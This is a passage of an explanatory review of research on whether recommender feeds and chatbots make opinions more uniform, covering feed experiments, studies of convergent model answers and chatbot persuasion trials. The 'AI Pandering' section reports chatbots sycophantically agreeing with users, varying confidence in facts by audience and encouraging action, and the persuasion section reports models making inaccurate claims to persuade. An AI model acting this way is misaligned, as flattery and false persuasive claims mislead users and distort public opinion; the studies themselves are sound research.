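| | No recommender | Basic recommender | Version that marks down popular products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of sales | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Products the average customer knows | 5.98 | 6.33 | 6.79 |
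| Different products the average customer buys | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.83 |

With the second version, the average customer discovered more products and bought a wider range of them, yet overall sales became more concentrated. This can happen if, for example, ten people each listen to a different record and a recommender then adds the same hit to everyone's list. Each person now hears two records instead of one, but half of all listening goes to the hit. These listeners would truthfully report that the recommender had widened their range, so users' own impressions are poor evidence about homogenisation.

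The effect of the second version was small, and in 17% of runs it made sales more diverse. It also slightly increased diversity on average when recommendations informed customers without tempting them. A list of the five best-selling products produced a higher Gini coefficient (0.85) than either version, so a shop that replaced its best-seller list with either recommender would spread its sales more widely.

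Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, focused on the retraining. They simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. Each user chose one item per round, weighing how much they expected to like it against its place in the list. Ten new items arrived every round. They measured how similar two users' choices had become by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. In the example of the ten record listeners, this figure rises from zero to one third for every pair.

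People with similar tastes would make overlapping choices even with a perfect recommender, so Chaney and colleagues used one that knew everyone's true tastes as their baseline. When they trained each realistic recommender only once, similar users' choices overlapped slightly more than under the baseline, and the excess then faded. When they retrained it every round on all the choices so far, the excess kept growing, with no corresponding benefit to users. Randomly paired users' choices also became more alike than under the baseline. The effect was largest for a recommender that ranked items by popularity and smallest for one that matched item descriptions to users' interests.

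The users the system served worst also tended to have converged most with their nearest neighbour. A plausible reason is that a system with a simplified model of taste fits unusual people badly and steers them towards what the majority likes. In a preliminary test, the researchers reweighted the training data to correct for the recommender's influence, which made users better off and less alike. At least some of the convergence therefore came from errors in what the system learned and was not necessary for good recommendations.

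Tastes in this simulation are fixed, so it can only show people behaving more alike, not coming to want the same things. If someone switched the recommender off, the simulated users would go back to choosing for themselves. Homogenisation of opinion would be harder to undo, but it also requires people's opinions to change, which neither simulation models.

### The Music Lab experiment

The models' results also depend on real people responding to popularity as the models assume. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested this on 14,341 visitors to a website built for the study, most of them recruited from a site for teenagers. Participants saw a list of 48 songs by unknown bands and could listen to any of them. They rated each song they heard and could then download it.

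The researchers randomly assigned some participants to choose songs knowing only the names of the bands and songs. The others could also see how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero. This let them run the same process eight times with the same songs and the same kind of audience.

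In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than among people who chose independently, with popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less so. But different songs became hits in different worlds. The best songs, judged by the independent group's choices, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, while the rest could end up almost anywhere in the rankings.

The team first ran the experiment with the songs in a grid in random order, so the download count was the only clue to what others liked. When they ran it again with the most downloaded songs first, both the inequality and the differences between worlds increased. Ranking songs by popularity therefore seems to add to the effect of displaying their download counts, though some people may just have clicked on whatever was at the top. For a recommender, the reason hardly matters, since following other people's choices and clicking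 on the top item would both keep the feedback loop going.

Music Lab did not use algorithmic personalisation, and people can download a song without adopting a belief. The researchers expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews add to it. The experiment is good evidence that popularity feedback influences people's choices. It also shows that the number of separate worlds matters, since eight worlds with separate download counts produced eight different sets of favourites, and one shared set of counts would have produced only one.

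### Converging inside groups, diverging between them

The better-known fear about social media is that it divides people. The activist Eli Pariser wrote about this in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two versions of this fear: filter bubbles, in which the system recommends more of what a person has already consumed, and rabbit holes, in which each recommendation is also more extreme than the last.

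In the uptake model, a filter bubble can homogenise and divide people at the same time. The earlier example had two camps centred on 30 and 70, with a standard deviation of 10 within each and 22.4 overall. If a feed shows everyone in a camp the same material and uptake is one third, the standard deviation within each camp falls to 6.7, wherever the material falls on the scale. The effect on the whole population depends on how extreme the material is. If it matches each camp's average, the averages don't change and the overall standard deviation falls to 21.1. If it is at 20 for the lower camp and 80 for the upper camp, the averages move apart to 26.7 and 73.3, and the overall standard deviation rises to 24.3.

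The national spread of opinion stays the same if each camp's feed is about four points beyond that camp's average. Below that point, a filter bubble narrows the spread, though by much less than a single feed that showed everybody 50, which would cut the standard deviation to 14.9. Above it, the country polarises while people's own surroundings become more uniform. In Music Lab, people also agreed within each world and disagreed between worlds, although chance rather than ideology decided what people in each world liked.

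Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, looked at the Facebook feeds of all active adult users in the United States in the summer of 2020. For the median user, 50.4% of posts came from friends, pages and groups on the user's own political side, and 14.7% from the other side. About one user in five got more than three quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. Posts about politics made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw.

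These figures show who posted the material, not what it said, so they can't show whether it was more extreme than the views of the camp that read it. For YouTube, Liu and colleagues analysed video transcripts and found that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate recommendations, the opposite of a rabbit hole. But the recommendations they collected weren't tailored to anyone's viewing history. They cite an earlier test with automated accounts that found a small drift towards more extreme videos.

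### Experiments that changed the slant of a feed

Nyhan and colleagues tested whether showing people fewer like-minded posts would reduce polarisation. Their experiment on Facebook involved 23,377 consenting users and ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, a period that included the presidential election. For a randomly chosen half, the platform demoted everything from like-minded sources. Such sources then supplied 36.2% of the posts these users saw, against 53.7% in the control group. The share from sources on the other side was 27.9%, against 20.7% in the control group, and sources with no clear leaning made up the rest of the difference.

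The researchers compared the groups on eight measures of political attitudes, including how extreme people's ideology was and how much they disliked the other party. None changed measurably, and the data ruled out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. Several of these measures recorded how far people sided with their own camp, so opposite shifts by liberals and conservatives could not cancel out, which makes the study more informative about the spread of opinion than one that tracks only a left-right average. The results suggest that three months of a less one-sided feed did little or nothing to bring the two camps' views closer together.

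Meta employees worked on the study, but the academic authors had the final say on the analysis, and the company could not block publication. A more serious limitation is that the experiment only reduced like-minded content, because the team thought increasing it would be ethically riskier. Reducing such content might have a smaller effect than increasing it. Participants also partly offset the change, because they became more likely to like, share or comment on the like-minded posts they still saw.

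Liu and colleagues did add slant, though for a much shorter time. Their team included Chaney and Stewart, who had earlier simulated the homogenising feedback loop. They built a website that looked like YouTube and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments between 2021 and 2024. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. Some always got two recommendations from each side, while others got three that agreed with the video they had just watched and one that didn't. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

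The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but barely changed their opinions. Compared with people of the same politics who got balanced recommendations, liberals chose a share of liberal videos 6 percentage points higher, and conservatives chose a share 12 points lower. The only detectable shifts in opinion came in one of the two minimum-wage experiments. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), conservatives there moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05.

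In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed series of videos on the minimum wage. The researchers detected no greater effect from series that grew steadily more extreme than from series that stayed at one level. Moderates' views did shift modestly depending on which side's videos they were given, so the videos could persuade some people.

The slanted and balanced versions differed in only one of every four recommendations, and nobody should expect a single session to radicalise anyone. Liu and colleagues accept that their results can't rule out effects that build up over months or years, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. But the results do make it hard to believe that a modest slant quickly changes ordinary users' views.

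These results do not support the fear of homogenisation either. Slanted material must persuade people if it is to drive two camps apart or draw the members of one camp together. If people adopt almost none of the views in their feeds, filter bubbles do little harm, but showing everyone the same feed would also do little to make them agree.

### Experiments that switched the ranking on or off

Researchers can also measure a feed's influence by removing the ranking. In a second study of the 2020 election, Andrew Guess and co-authors (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. They measured the effects between two weeks and three months after the start, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*. People saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but their attitudes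 and their hostility towards the other party didn't change detectably.

Nearly everyone in the earlier study had presumably used the ranked feed for years, so switching it off tested whether its influence wears off, not whether it had any. For a few years, the result still looked like strong evidence that feed algorithms have no political influence. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) identified this problem in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* and tested switching the feed on as well as off.

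In a paid experiment in the summer of 2023, active X users in the United States were randomly assigned to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, about 1,200 had been using the chronological feed. Among these, the people who switched to the algorithmic feed ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on a combined index of policy priorities and views on current events than those who stayed put. Of those who switched, 40.9% had a negative view of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33.4% of those who didn't. Among people who had started on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one changed none of these attitudes.

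The change in what people saw suggests why. News organisations accounted for 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed but 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. People who tried the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, and those accounts would still appear in their feed after they switched the algorithm off. This could explain why the earlier study found nothing. Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed differ from those who accept the default. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but couldn't adjust for personality.

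X's algorithm promoted conservative posts to users of both parties, raising the conservative share of political posts shown to Democrats from 5.4% to 9.3%. The resulting shift to the right seems to have come almost entirely from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved. That pattern would widen the gap between the parties on these issues, whereas an equal shift among all users would have caused no obvious change in the spread of opinion. The sample was too small to be sure of the pattern, and neither party loyalty nor hostility towards the other party changed.

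This unequal uptake fits the bounded-confidence models, in which people ignore views too far from their own. It also makes it harder for a feed to bring everyone to a single orthodoxy, since a recommender could push everyone in the same direction and move only those already leaning that way.

Other experiments show that a feed can change political feelings. In one cited by Gauthier and colleagues, researchers reordered people's X feeds to show more or fewer posts expressing partisan hatred or anti-democratic attitudes, and this changed how people felt about the other party. In a 2018 experiment they also cite, people who deactivated their Facebook accounts became less polarised. Taken at face value, that result means Facebook was widening the spread of opinion, whereas a singularity of thought would require the spread to narrow.

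### What happens to a whole population

Most of these experiments compare average opinion between groups, which can't reveal a change in spread. Even the Facebook study's measures of loyalty to one's own side would miss a side's opinions becoming more uniform around the same average. Researchers could test for a change in spread directly, using data they already have, by comparing the standard deviation of opinion in the two groups after the treatment.

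That test needs large groups. Gauthier and colleagues had about 600 people on each side of the comparison among those who had started with X's chronological feed. With groups of that size, the two groups' standard deviations will typically differ by about 4% through chance alone. Suppose a feed shows everyone the same material and moves their views 1% of the way towards it each week. After seven weeks the standard deviation will have fallen by 7%, which a study of this size could easily miss. After two years it will have fallen by 65% if nothing pulls people back. If their old convictions do pull them back, the narrowing might never go much beyond 7%, and a seven-week experiment can't show which of these outcomes to expect.

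The Facebook study provides a little evidence against the idea that years of exposure gradually make people's views more rigid. If they did, newcomers might have reacted more strongly than long-time users to a change in their feed, but Nyhan and colleagues found no such difference. However, the study had no participants who had never used social media, and by 2020 even newcomers had friends who had been on Facebook for a decade.

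Experiments that change one person's feed and leave everyone else's alone have difficulty measuring a ranking algorithm's full effect. Participants still talk to friends who use the ordinary feed, and the posts they read come from writers competing for attention in it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content* makes this criticism of the 2020 experiments. A ranking system may influence attitudes by changing what people choose to post, and switching it off for a few thousand readers doesn't remove that effect. On X, for example, a newspaper that loses more than half its visibility has good reason to write more like an activist. If it does, readers of the chronological feed will also see the change, and comparing the two feeds will understate the algorithm's effect.

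The same difficulty applies to convergence. If a recommender gave the whole country the same few topics to talk about, people without an account would hear about them at work, and the control group would converge too. The experiment would show no difference between the groups, however large the effect on the country.

Music Lab avoided this problem by separating its participants into worlds that developed independently. A similar experiment on opinion would assign whole towns or networks of friends to different feeds for a year or more, then survey the range of views within and between these groups. Outside researchers can pay a few thousand volunteers to change a setting, as Gauthier and colleagues did, but only the platforms could change the feeds of an entire town.

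## Whether chatbots give everyone the same answers

More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, and over 100 million of them pay for it, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing a December 2026 Bloomberg report. In February, OpenAI put the weekly figure at 900 million. Google's Gemini app has reached a billion monthly users, 350 million more than a year earlier, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Google's AI Mode, which answers search queries with generated text, also had more than a billion monthly users by July, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*. Many people presumably appear in all three counts.

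Only a few companies serve all these people, but estimates of ChatGPT's share vary widely. The company Graphite estimated that ChatGPT accounted for more than 81% of the 76 billion sessions on six chatbots in September 2026 (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026). Yet Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, had put its share at less than half in June, and Constantin (2026), in *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*, describes a market that is becoming more fragmented as it grows. ChatGPT's share is unlikely to have risen by thirty points in three months, so the two estimates probably count different things. Counting sessions, for instance, gives more weight to people who open the app many times a day.

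If ChatGPT has 81% of sessions, two randomly chosen sessions will both use ChatGPT about 66% of the time. If its share is 50%, that falls to 25%, and the case for homogenisation depends much more on whether rival products give similar answers. In the Music Lab experiment, separate groups of listeners ended up with different hits. Rival chatbots could similarly preserve several sets of opinions, provided their developers worked independently of each other.

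### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether models answer alike when there is no single right answer. They began with short English queries that real users had sent to GPT-4, and had another model sort them. It classed 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as having one valid answer, so about three quarters of the usable queries left room for variety. Of the open-ended ones, 58% asked for some kind of creative writing. But 22.6% were analytical or interpretive questions, where the answer is more likely to contain an opinion. (A query could fall into several categories.)

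The team then put 100 of the open-ended questions to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They compared the answers using embeddings, which turn texts into long lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists, treated as arrows, is 1 when the arrows point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated.

When one model answered the same question 50 times, the answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. By comparison, answers to two different questions typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

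Some of the overlap was word for word. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." That match isn't so surprising, since the models come from the same company. It is more surprising that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from a Chinese and an American company, shared several phrases in an advertisement for phone cases. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share sources of data or train on text that other models wrote, but they don't settle on a cause.

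The sampling settings may account for some of the repetition. The models chose each word from only the most likely options, which together made up 90% of the probability, excluding the rarest. But with a setting meant to produce more varied text, 61.2% of pairs of answers still scored above 0.8 for similarity.

The more serious problem is the choice of baseline. Any two answers to the same question have something in common, so comparing them with answers to different questions exaggerates their similarity. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter baseline of answers to the same question that express different ideas. For example, one answer might compare time to a river and another to a thief.

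They found such pairs in two ways, using answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. First, a language model labelled the main idea in each answer to 15 of the questions, and 20% of the pairs with different labels scored above 0.8. Second, they grouped answers to 50 questions by their embeddings, and 32% of the pairs from different groups scored above 0.8. A score above 0.8 therefore isn't enough to conclude that two answers contain the same idea. But some of the effect remains, because the original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

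In the most famous example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and a plot of the answers showed two clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues then had a language model label the metaphors in answers from 43 of the original study's models, and found a river in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%. Among 15 mostly newer models, the river's share was 80.5%. The two-cluster description was therefore wrong, but the answers were even more alike than it implied.

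That is still weak evidence of a collapse. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Finding out whether the models are narrower than people would require asking people the same questions, which neither team managed. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, which doesn't mean that the models are diverse.

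### Naming a tree

For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models from more than twenty developers 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model normally received each prompt eight times, and the study collected 78,348 valid answers. Parikh counted two answers as the same only if they were the same word, without using embeddings.

Oaks made up 95% of the trees the models named, hammers 95% of the tools, and the Sahara 99% of the deserts. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single word made up at least 80% of the answers, and in the median category the most common word made up 58%. When asked only to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

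A human baseline exists for some categories, because psychologists have long asked people to list examples of things such as trees and fruits. Parikh compared the models' answers with the first answers given by American undergraduates around 2004. The models were more concentrated in 18 of 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. For trees, only 31% of the students named an oak first. Two answers drawn at random from the models would both be "oak" about 90% of the time, compared with about 10% for two drawn from the students.

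The comparison is imperfect because the students listed as many examples as they could, while the models gave only one. But students at American universities are a narrow group, and a broader sample of people would probably have varied more.

In one of the two exceptions, students were asked to name a country, and 66% named their own, the United States. The models named it twice in 820 answers and otherwise gave Japan, France, Canada and others. The students look more uniform only because they all lived in the same place. Presumably, people in fifty countries would give answers that varied by country, while a chatbot, which has no home country, would draw on the same short list for all of them. People's answers often vary because their circumstances differ, and this kind of variety preserves the spread of opinion in the uptake model.

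The instruction to answer in one word didn't cause the convergence, since the models' first choice was still an oak 95% of the time when Parikh dropped it. Word frequency alone doesn't explain the convergence either. The most popular answer was also the most frequent English word among the candidates in only 14 of 96 categories. Picking among the same candidates in proportion to their frequency would have given the models' favourites an average share of 12%, but their actual share was 63%.

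Models that avoid the most common answer tend to agree on the second choice, so looking for such a model doesn't help much. Of the condiments named other than ketchup, 91% were mustard. Answers from the 87 models by major developers, the ones most people use, were at least as concentrated as those from the full set, so small or obscure models don't explain the convergence. Someone who asks three assistants the same question is therefore getting less independent advice than it seems, at least on questions this trivial.

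### How post-training narrows answers

A base model is trained only to predict text, so it must be able to continue anything from a forestry manual to a poem. Post-training makes it write as one particular speaker. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. They then train it on preferences, which raises the probability of answers that raters liked. Often they add a round of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and is adjusted according to the score each one receives.

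Training on scores can narrow answers even when nobody wants it to. In the commonest version, the developer first builds a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. The developer then adjusts the assistant to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. If this works perfectly, the new probability of an answer *y* is

new(y) ∝ old(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

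where *r* is the score and *β* the strength of the penalty. Suppose two answers were equally likely before, people like them equally well, but the reward model happens to score one of them 0.1 higher. With *β* at 0.05, the lucky answer now appears 88% of the time. If the gap in scores is 0.2, it appears 98% of the time. The exponential turns a trivial difference in score into a near-monopoly.

Reward models seem to make this kind of error. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers and compared the ratings with the scores of leading reward models. The scores tracked human ratings noticeably less well among answers that people considered about equally good, and among answers on which raters disagreed. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so training on that score cannot reflect the fact that half the public loves an answer and half dislikes it.

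This account is plausible, but it doesn't fit the timing of the convergence in Parikh's data very well. A few developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of post-training. Parikh put the 96 prompts to these copies and counted how often they gave the favourite answer of the 105 models in the census:

| Model | Base model | After example answers | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
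|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

In all three, the biggest shift towards the consensus came from training the model to imitate example answers, before any scoring of outputs. The later stages changed little, and in Tülu they moved the model slightly away from the consensus.

Part of that first step is learning to answer at all, because a base model given "Name a tree" may carry on with something else. To get round this, Parikh looked at the probabilities that the models assigned to the six or so leading candidates in each category. The base models already ranked the eventual favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. In the largest model, fine-tuning left that proportion unchanged but raised the favourite's average share of the probability from 44% to 58%. The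 preference for oak was therefore already present in the text that people wrote, and post-training strengthened it.

"Serendipity" has a different history. The largest base model never picked it in 199 attempts, but after fine-tuning it was the top choice, at 14%. Parikh searched the fine-tuning data and found the word in only 395 of 2.15 million examples. Some of these contained an imaginary random-word tool, made up by a language model, that returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. This may be a small case of one model's tendency passing to another through training data, but the evidence is only correlational. Later training reduced the word's share to 2%, so this model can't explain why models across the field choose the word so often.

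Work by Mingyi Liu, which Parikh cites, uses a different measure and traces the loss of variety within a model to preference training, a later stage. The two results may be compatible, since the nouns a model uses most can become fixed before it loses variety in how it develops a paragraph. All the models in the table are open and much smaller than the products that a billion people use, and nobody outside the leading companies can repeat the analysis on those products.

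Developers have some control over how uniform a model's answers are. DeepSeek built two versions of its V3 model on the same base, and the earlier version gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, compared with only 7 for the later one. Successive releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen have become more conventional, while several recent Claude models have become less so. Parikh found no clear trend across the major developers after separating small models from large ones. Letting a model reason before it answers made the answers more conventional in 22 of 25 cases. This is a little worrying because reasoning also makes models better at difficult questions.

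### From words to opinions

Naming a tree doesn't involve taking a position, so a model that always picks the oak might still give a balanced account of abortion. There is less evidence on opinions. An early study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), compared models' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of the American public. In Parikh's summary, the models' opinions clustered around those of one demographic group. Developers have since replaced those models, so the result is mainly of historical interest. Parikh also cites a dashboard from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, in which models forced to choose between options rank them almost identically. This probably overstates the agreement that users see, because a chatbot that isn't forced to choose might answer a contested question by saying that it depends.

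Wright and colleagues, in *Epistemic diversity and knowledge collapse in large language models* (2025), measured how varied the factual claims in models' answers are. According to Parikh, the study found that all 27 models gave a less diverse set of claims than a web search. A web search is a better baseline than most because many people would otherwise use one. The models' readers aren't necessarily worse informed, since some of the extra claims on the web are false, and a searcher who reads only the first result sees little of the variety. But a reader who wants to find a minority view is more likely to come across one in a list of links.

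The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* describes two experiments on chatbots and politics that Stephanie Brandl and colleagues ran in February and March 2026, around a Danish general election. They tested models including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. In the first experiment, the models filled in questionnaires that Danish newspapers and broadcasters use to match voters with candidates. All of them came out at or left of the centre, close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party. Brandl says colleagues in Germany, Norway and the Netherlands have found the same.

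This supports the second premise, since different companies' models take similar positions in several countries. If everyone asked for the chatbot's own opinion and moved a third of the way towards it, the spread of Danish opinion would shrink by nearly a third and the average would shift somewhat to the left. But few voters use a chatbot this way. People who want advice on how to vote normally mention what they care about.

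The second experiment was closer to real use. The researchers invented voters from the questionnaire answers of actual candidates and asked the chatbots which party each voter should choose. The chatbots recommended three parties far too often, but these spanned the political spectrum: the Red–Green Alliance on the far left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the free-market right. Some models never gave the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice, even though the right-wing voters in the test presumably included some who agreed with them.

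Advice of this kind could reduce the number of parties that voters seriously consider while leaving the distance between left and right about the same. This loss would show up in a count of distinct answers but not in the standard deviation. Such advice would also hurt particular parties. A bias that shifts a few per cent of right-wing voters from Venstre to Liberal Alliance doesn't change which side wins, but it could change who leads the right.

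### The same chatbot with different users

The Danish voters got different recommendations because the chatbots knew their views. Chatbots may therefore adapt so well to each user that they don't homogenise opinion at all. *AI Pandering* (2026) is the most direct test of this so far. In it, language models played users with various political outlooks and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok over several turns. The simulated users never stated their ideology, so the chatbots had to infer it from how they talked.

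Both chatbots adjusted to the user by agreeing more, offering more validation and recommending news sources that matched the user's politics. They also expressed more or less confidence in the same facts depending on who was asking. In 60% to 90% of conversations, the chatbot moved towards the user's initial view. The effect appeared early and was strongest for the most extreme characters. In some conversations, the chatbot went on to encourage the user to act on their views in the real world.

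Simulated users may be more single-minded than real ones, who change the subject and contradict themselves. The range of 60% to 90% also measures only how often the chatbots moved towards the user's view, so a shift from neutral to mildly sympathetic would count the same as fully adopting a conspiracy theory.

The distance is what matters for the spread of opinion, and the uptake model shows why. Let *m* be the answer a chatbot gives to a stranger. Let *s* measure how far it then moves towards the user's own opinion *x*, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (a pure echo). The answer is

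a = (1 − s)m + sx

and a user with uptake *w* ends up at

y = [1 − w(1 − s)]x + w(1 − s)m

Sycophancy therefore has the same effect on the spread of opinion as lower uptake. With an uptake of one third and no sycophancy, the standard deviation of the two camps at 20 and 80 fell from 30 to 20. If the chatbot instead gives each user an answer halfway between its own position and theirs, the standard deviation falls only to 25.

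Moderate sycophancy delays convergence but doesn't prevent it. After five rounds, the standard deviation would be about 12 with *s* at one half, compared with just under 4 for a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer. It would stop falling only if the chatbot echoed its users completely or if users held on to their original convictions.

*AI Pandering* also found that the chatbots flattered some people more than others. To see how this could affect the spread of opinion, suppose equal numbers of people stand at 10, 40, 60 and 90. The chatbot echoes the two extreme groups and gives both moderate groups an answer of 50. If people move a third of the way toward the answer they get, the moderates move to 43.3 and 56.7 and the extremes stay where they are. The overall standard deviation falls only from 29.2 to 28.7, because most of it comes from the extremes. If the chatbot had told all four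 groups 50, it would have fallen to 19.4. So pandering to a committed minority could preserve most of the measured spread of opinion while people in the middle became more alike.

The chatbots in this test were responding to a type of person. A chatbot that infers someone is conservative and gives them its answer for conservatives is acting like a filter bubble rather than echoing that individual. It makes members of each camp more alike while leaving the camps about as far apart as they were. An audit could test for this by using characters with mixed opinions, such as a socialist who opposes immigration. A chatbot that echoes individuals would support that combination of views, while one that sorts people into types would push them towards a more typical set.

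Parikh's results are compatible with those of *AI Pandering* because they come from opposite situations. The prompts in the census revealed nothing about the person asking, and neither did those of Jiang and colleagues, who sent each question on its own. The simulated users in *AI Pandering* talked at length and revealed a lot about themselves. The same chatbot can give the standard answer to a bare question and then shift towards the user's opinions as they emerge.

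If so, the pressure towards uniformity is greatest where people have no opinion yet. Someone who has argued about immigration for years will probably reveal a position within a few messages and hear much of it repeated back. Someone who has just heard of a new tax proposal, and asks what it is and whether it's a good idea, has no opinion for the chatbot to flatter. That person gets much the same answer as everyone else who asks, quite possibly whichever leading chatbot they use. A survey of long-standing disputes would show little change while opinions on new questions formed around a common starting point. How many people adopt that starting point is a separate question, and there is now a good deal of experimental evidence on it.

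## Whether users take on the views of chatbots

A ten-minute conversation with a chatbot told to persuade can move a person's political opinion by about a tenth of the scale. People usually move less when nobody has told the chatbot to persuade them, and the few experiments on such conversations that measured the spread of opinion found that it did not narrow. How far the third premise holds therefore depends on what the chatbot has been told to do and how often people raise the subject.

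### Chatbots told to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest experiments of this kind, published in *Science* in December 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. The experiments covered 707 political issues and 76,977 British adults, who talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a fixed position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They could leave after two messages and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

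Agreement was on average 9.4 points higher than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the effect was 15.2 points. The researchers estimate that the best combination of model, instructions and training would have moved those people by 26.5 points.

The models persuaded people mainly by making factual claims, though not all of the claims were true. Models told to supply plenty of information were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be persuasive, and each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more movement in opinion. When one version of GPT-4o was told to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. This matters for homogenisation because it means a chatbot that gives everyone the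 same arguments loses very little influence.

A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. That is a lot for a single short conversation, though most of the effect had gone.

These are all shifts in average opinion, but the difference between 9.4 and 15.2 gives some indication of how the spread changed. If half the participants started out opposed, the other half moved only about 3.6 points on average, so the gap between the two halves shrank by about 11.6 points. Some of this narrowing comes from the limit of the scale, since someone who starts at 95 can move up only five points. But the uptake model also predicts narrowing when everybody hears the same case.

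Chatbots have similar effects on opinions about real elections. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* describes an experiment in which about 2,300 Americans rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris a few months before the 2024 election, then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of them. When the researchers repeated the experiment during the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the effect was larger, at about 10 points on a 100-point scale, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than competitive debaters, four of whom were world champions.

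Distrust of a chatbot reduces its influence on users' views but doesn't remove it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short message saying that the model was biased against the participant's party reduced how much the conversation corrected the misconception by 28%. If politicians on one side keep repeating such a message, their supporters will adopt a chatbot's views less than everyone else does, and a chatbot that gave everyone the same answer would bring the two sides together more slowly.

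Trials show that chatbots can narrow the range of opinion when instructed to, though ordinary chatbots have no such instruction. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, instructed chatbots to move each person towards the middle of a seven-point scale. In two trials, with 811 and 838 Americans, polarisation fell and was still lower a month later. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, had chatbots oppose the most polarised views of 1,035 participants, whose positions then became less polarised. Walter found that a fixed text did about as well as the chatbot, which is hard to reconcile with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message.

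### Writing assistants with a built-in slant

An assistant that completes people's sentences can persuade them less obviously than one that argues with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some participants wrote with a language-model assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. In *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, Waldron (2023) reports that these participants were twice as likely as those who wrote without the assistant to write a paragraph that agreed with it. They were also more likely to say in a later survey that they held that opinion.

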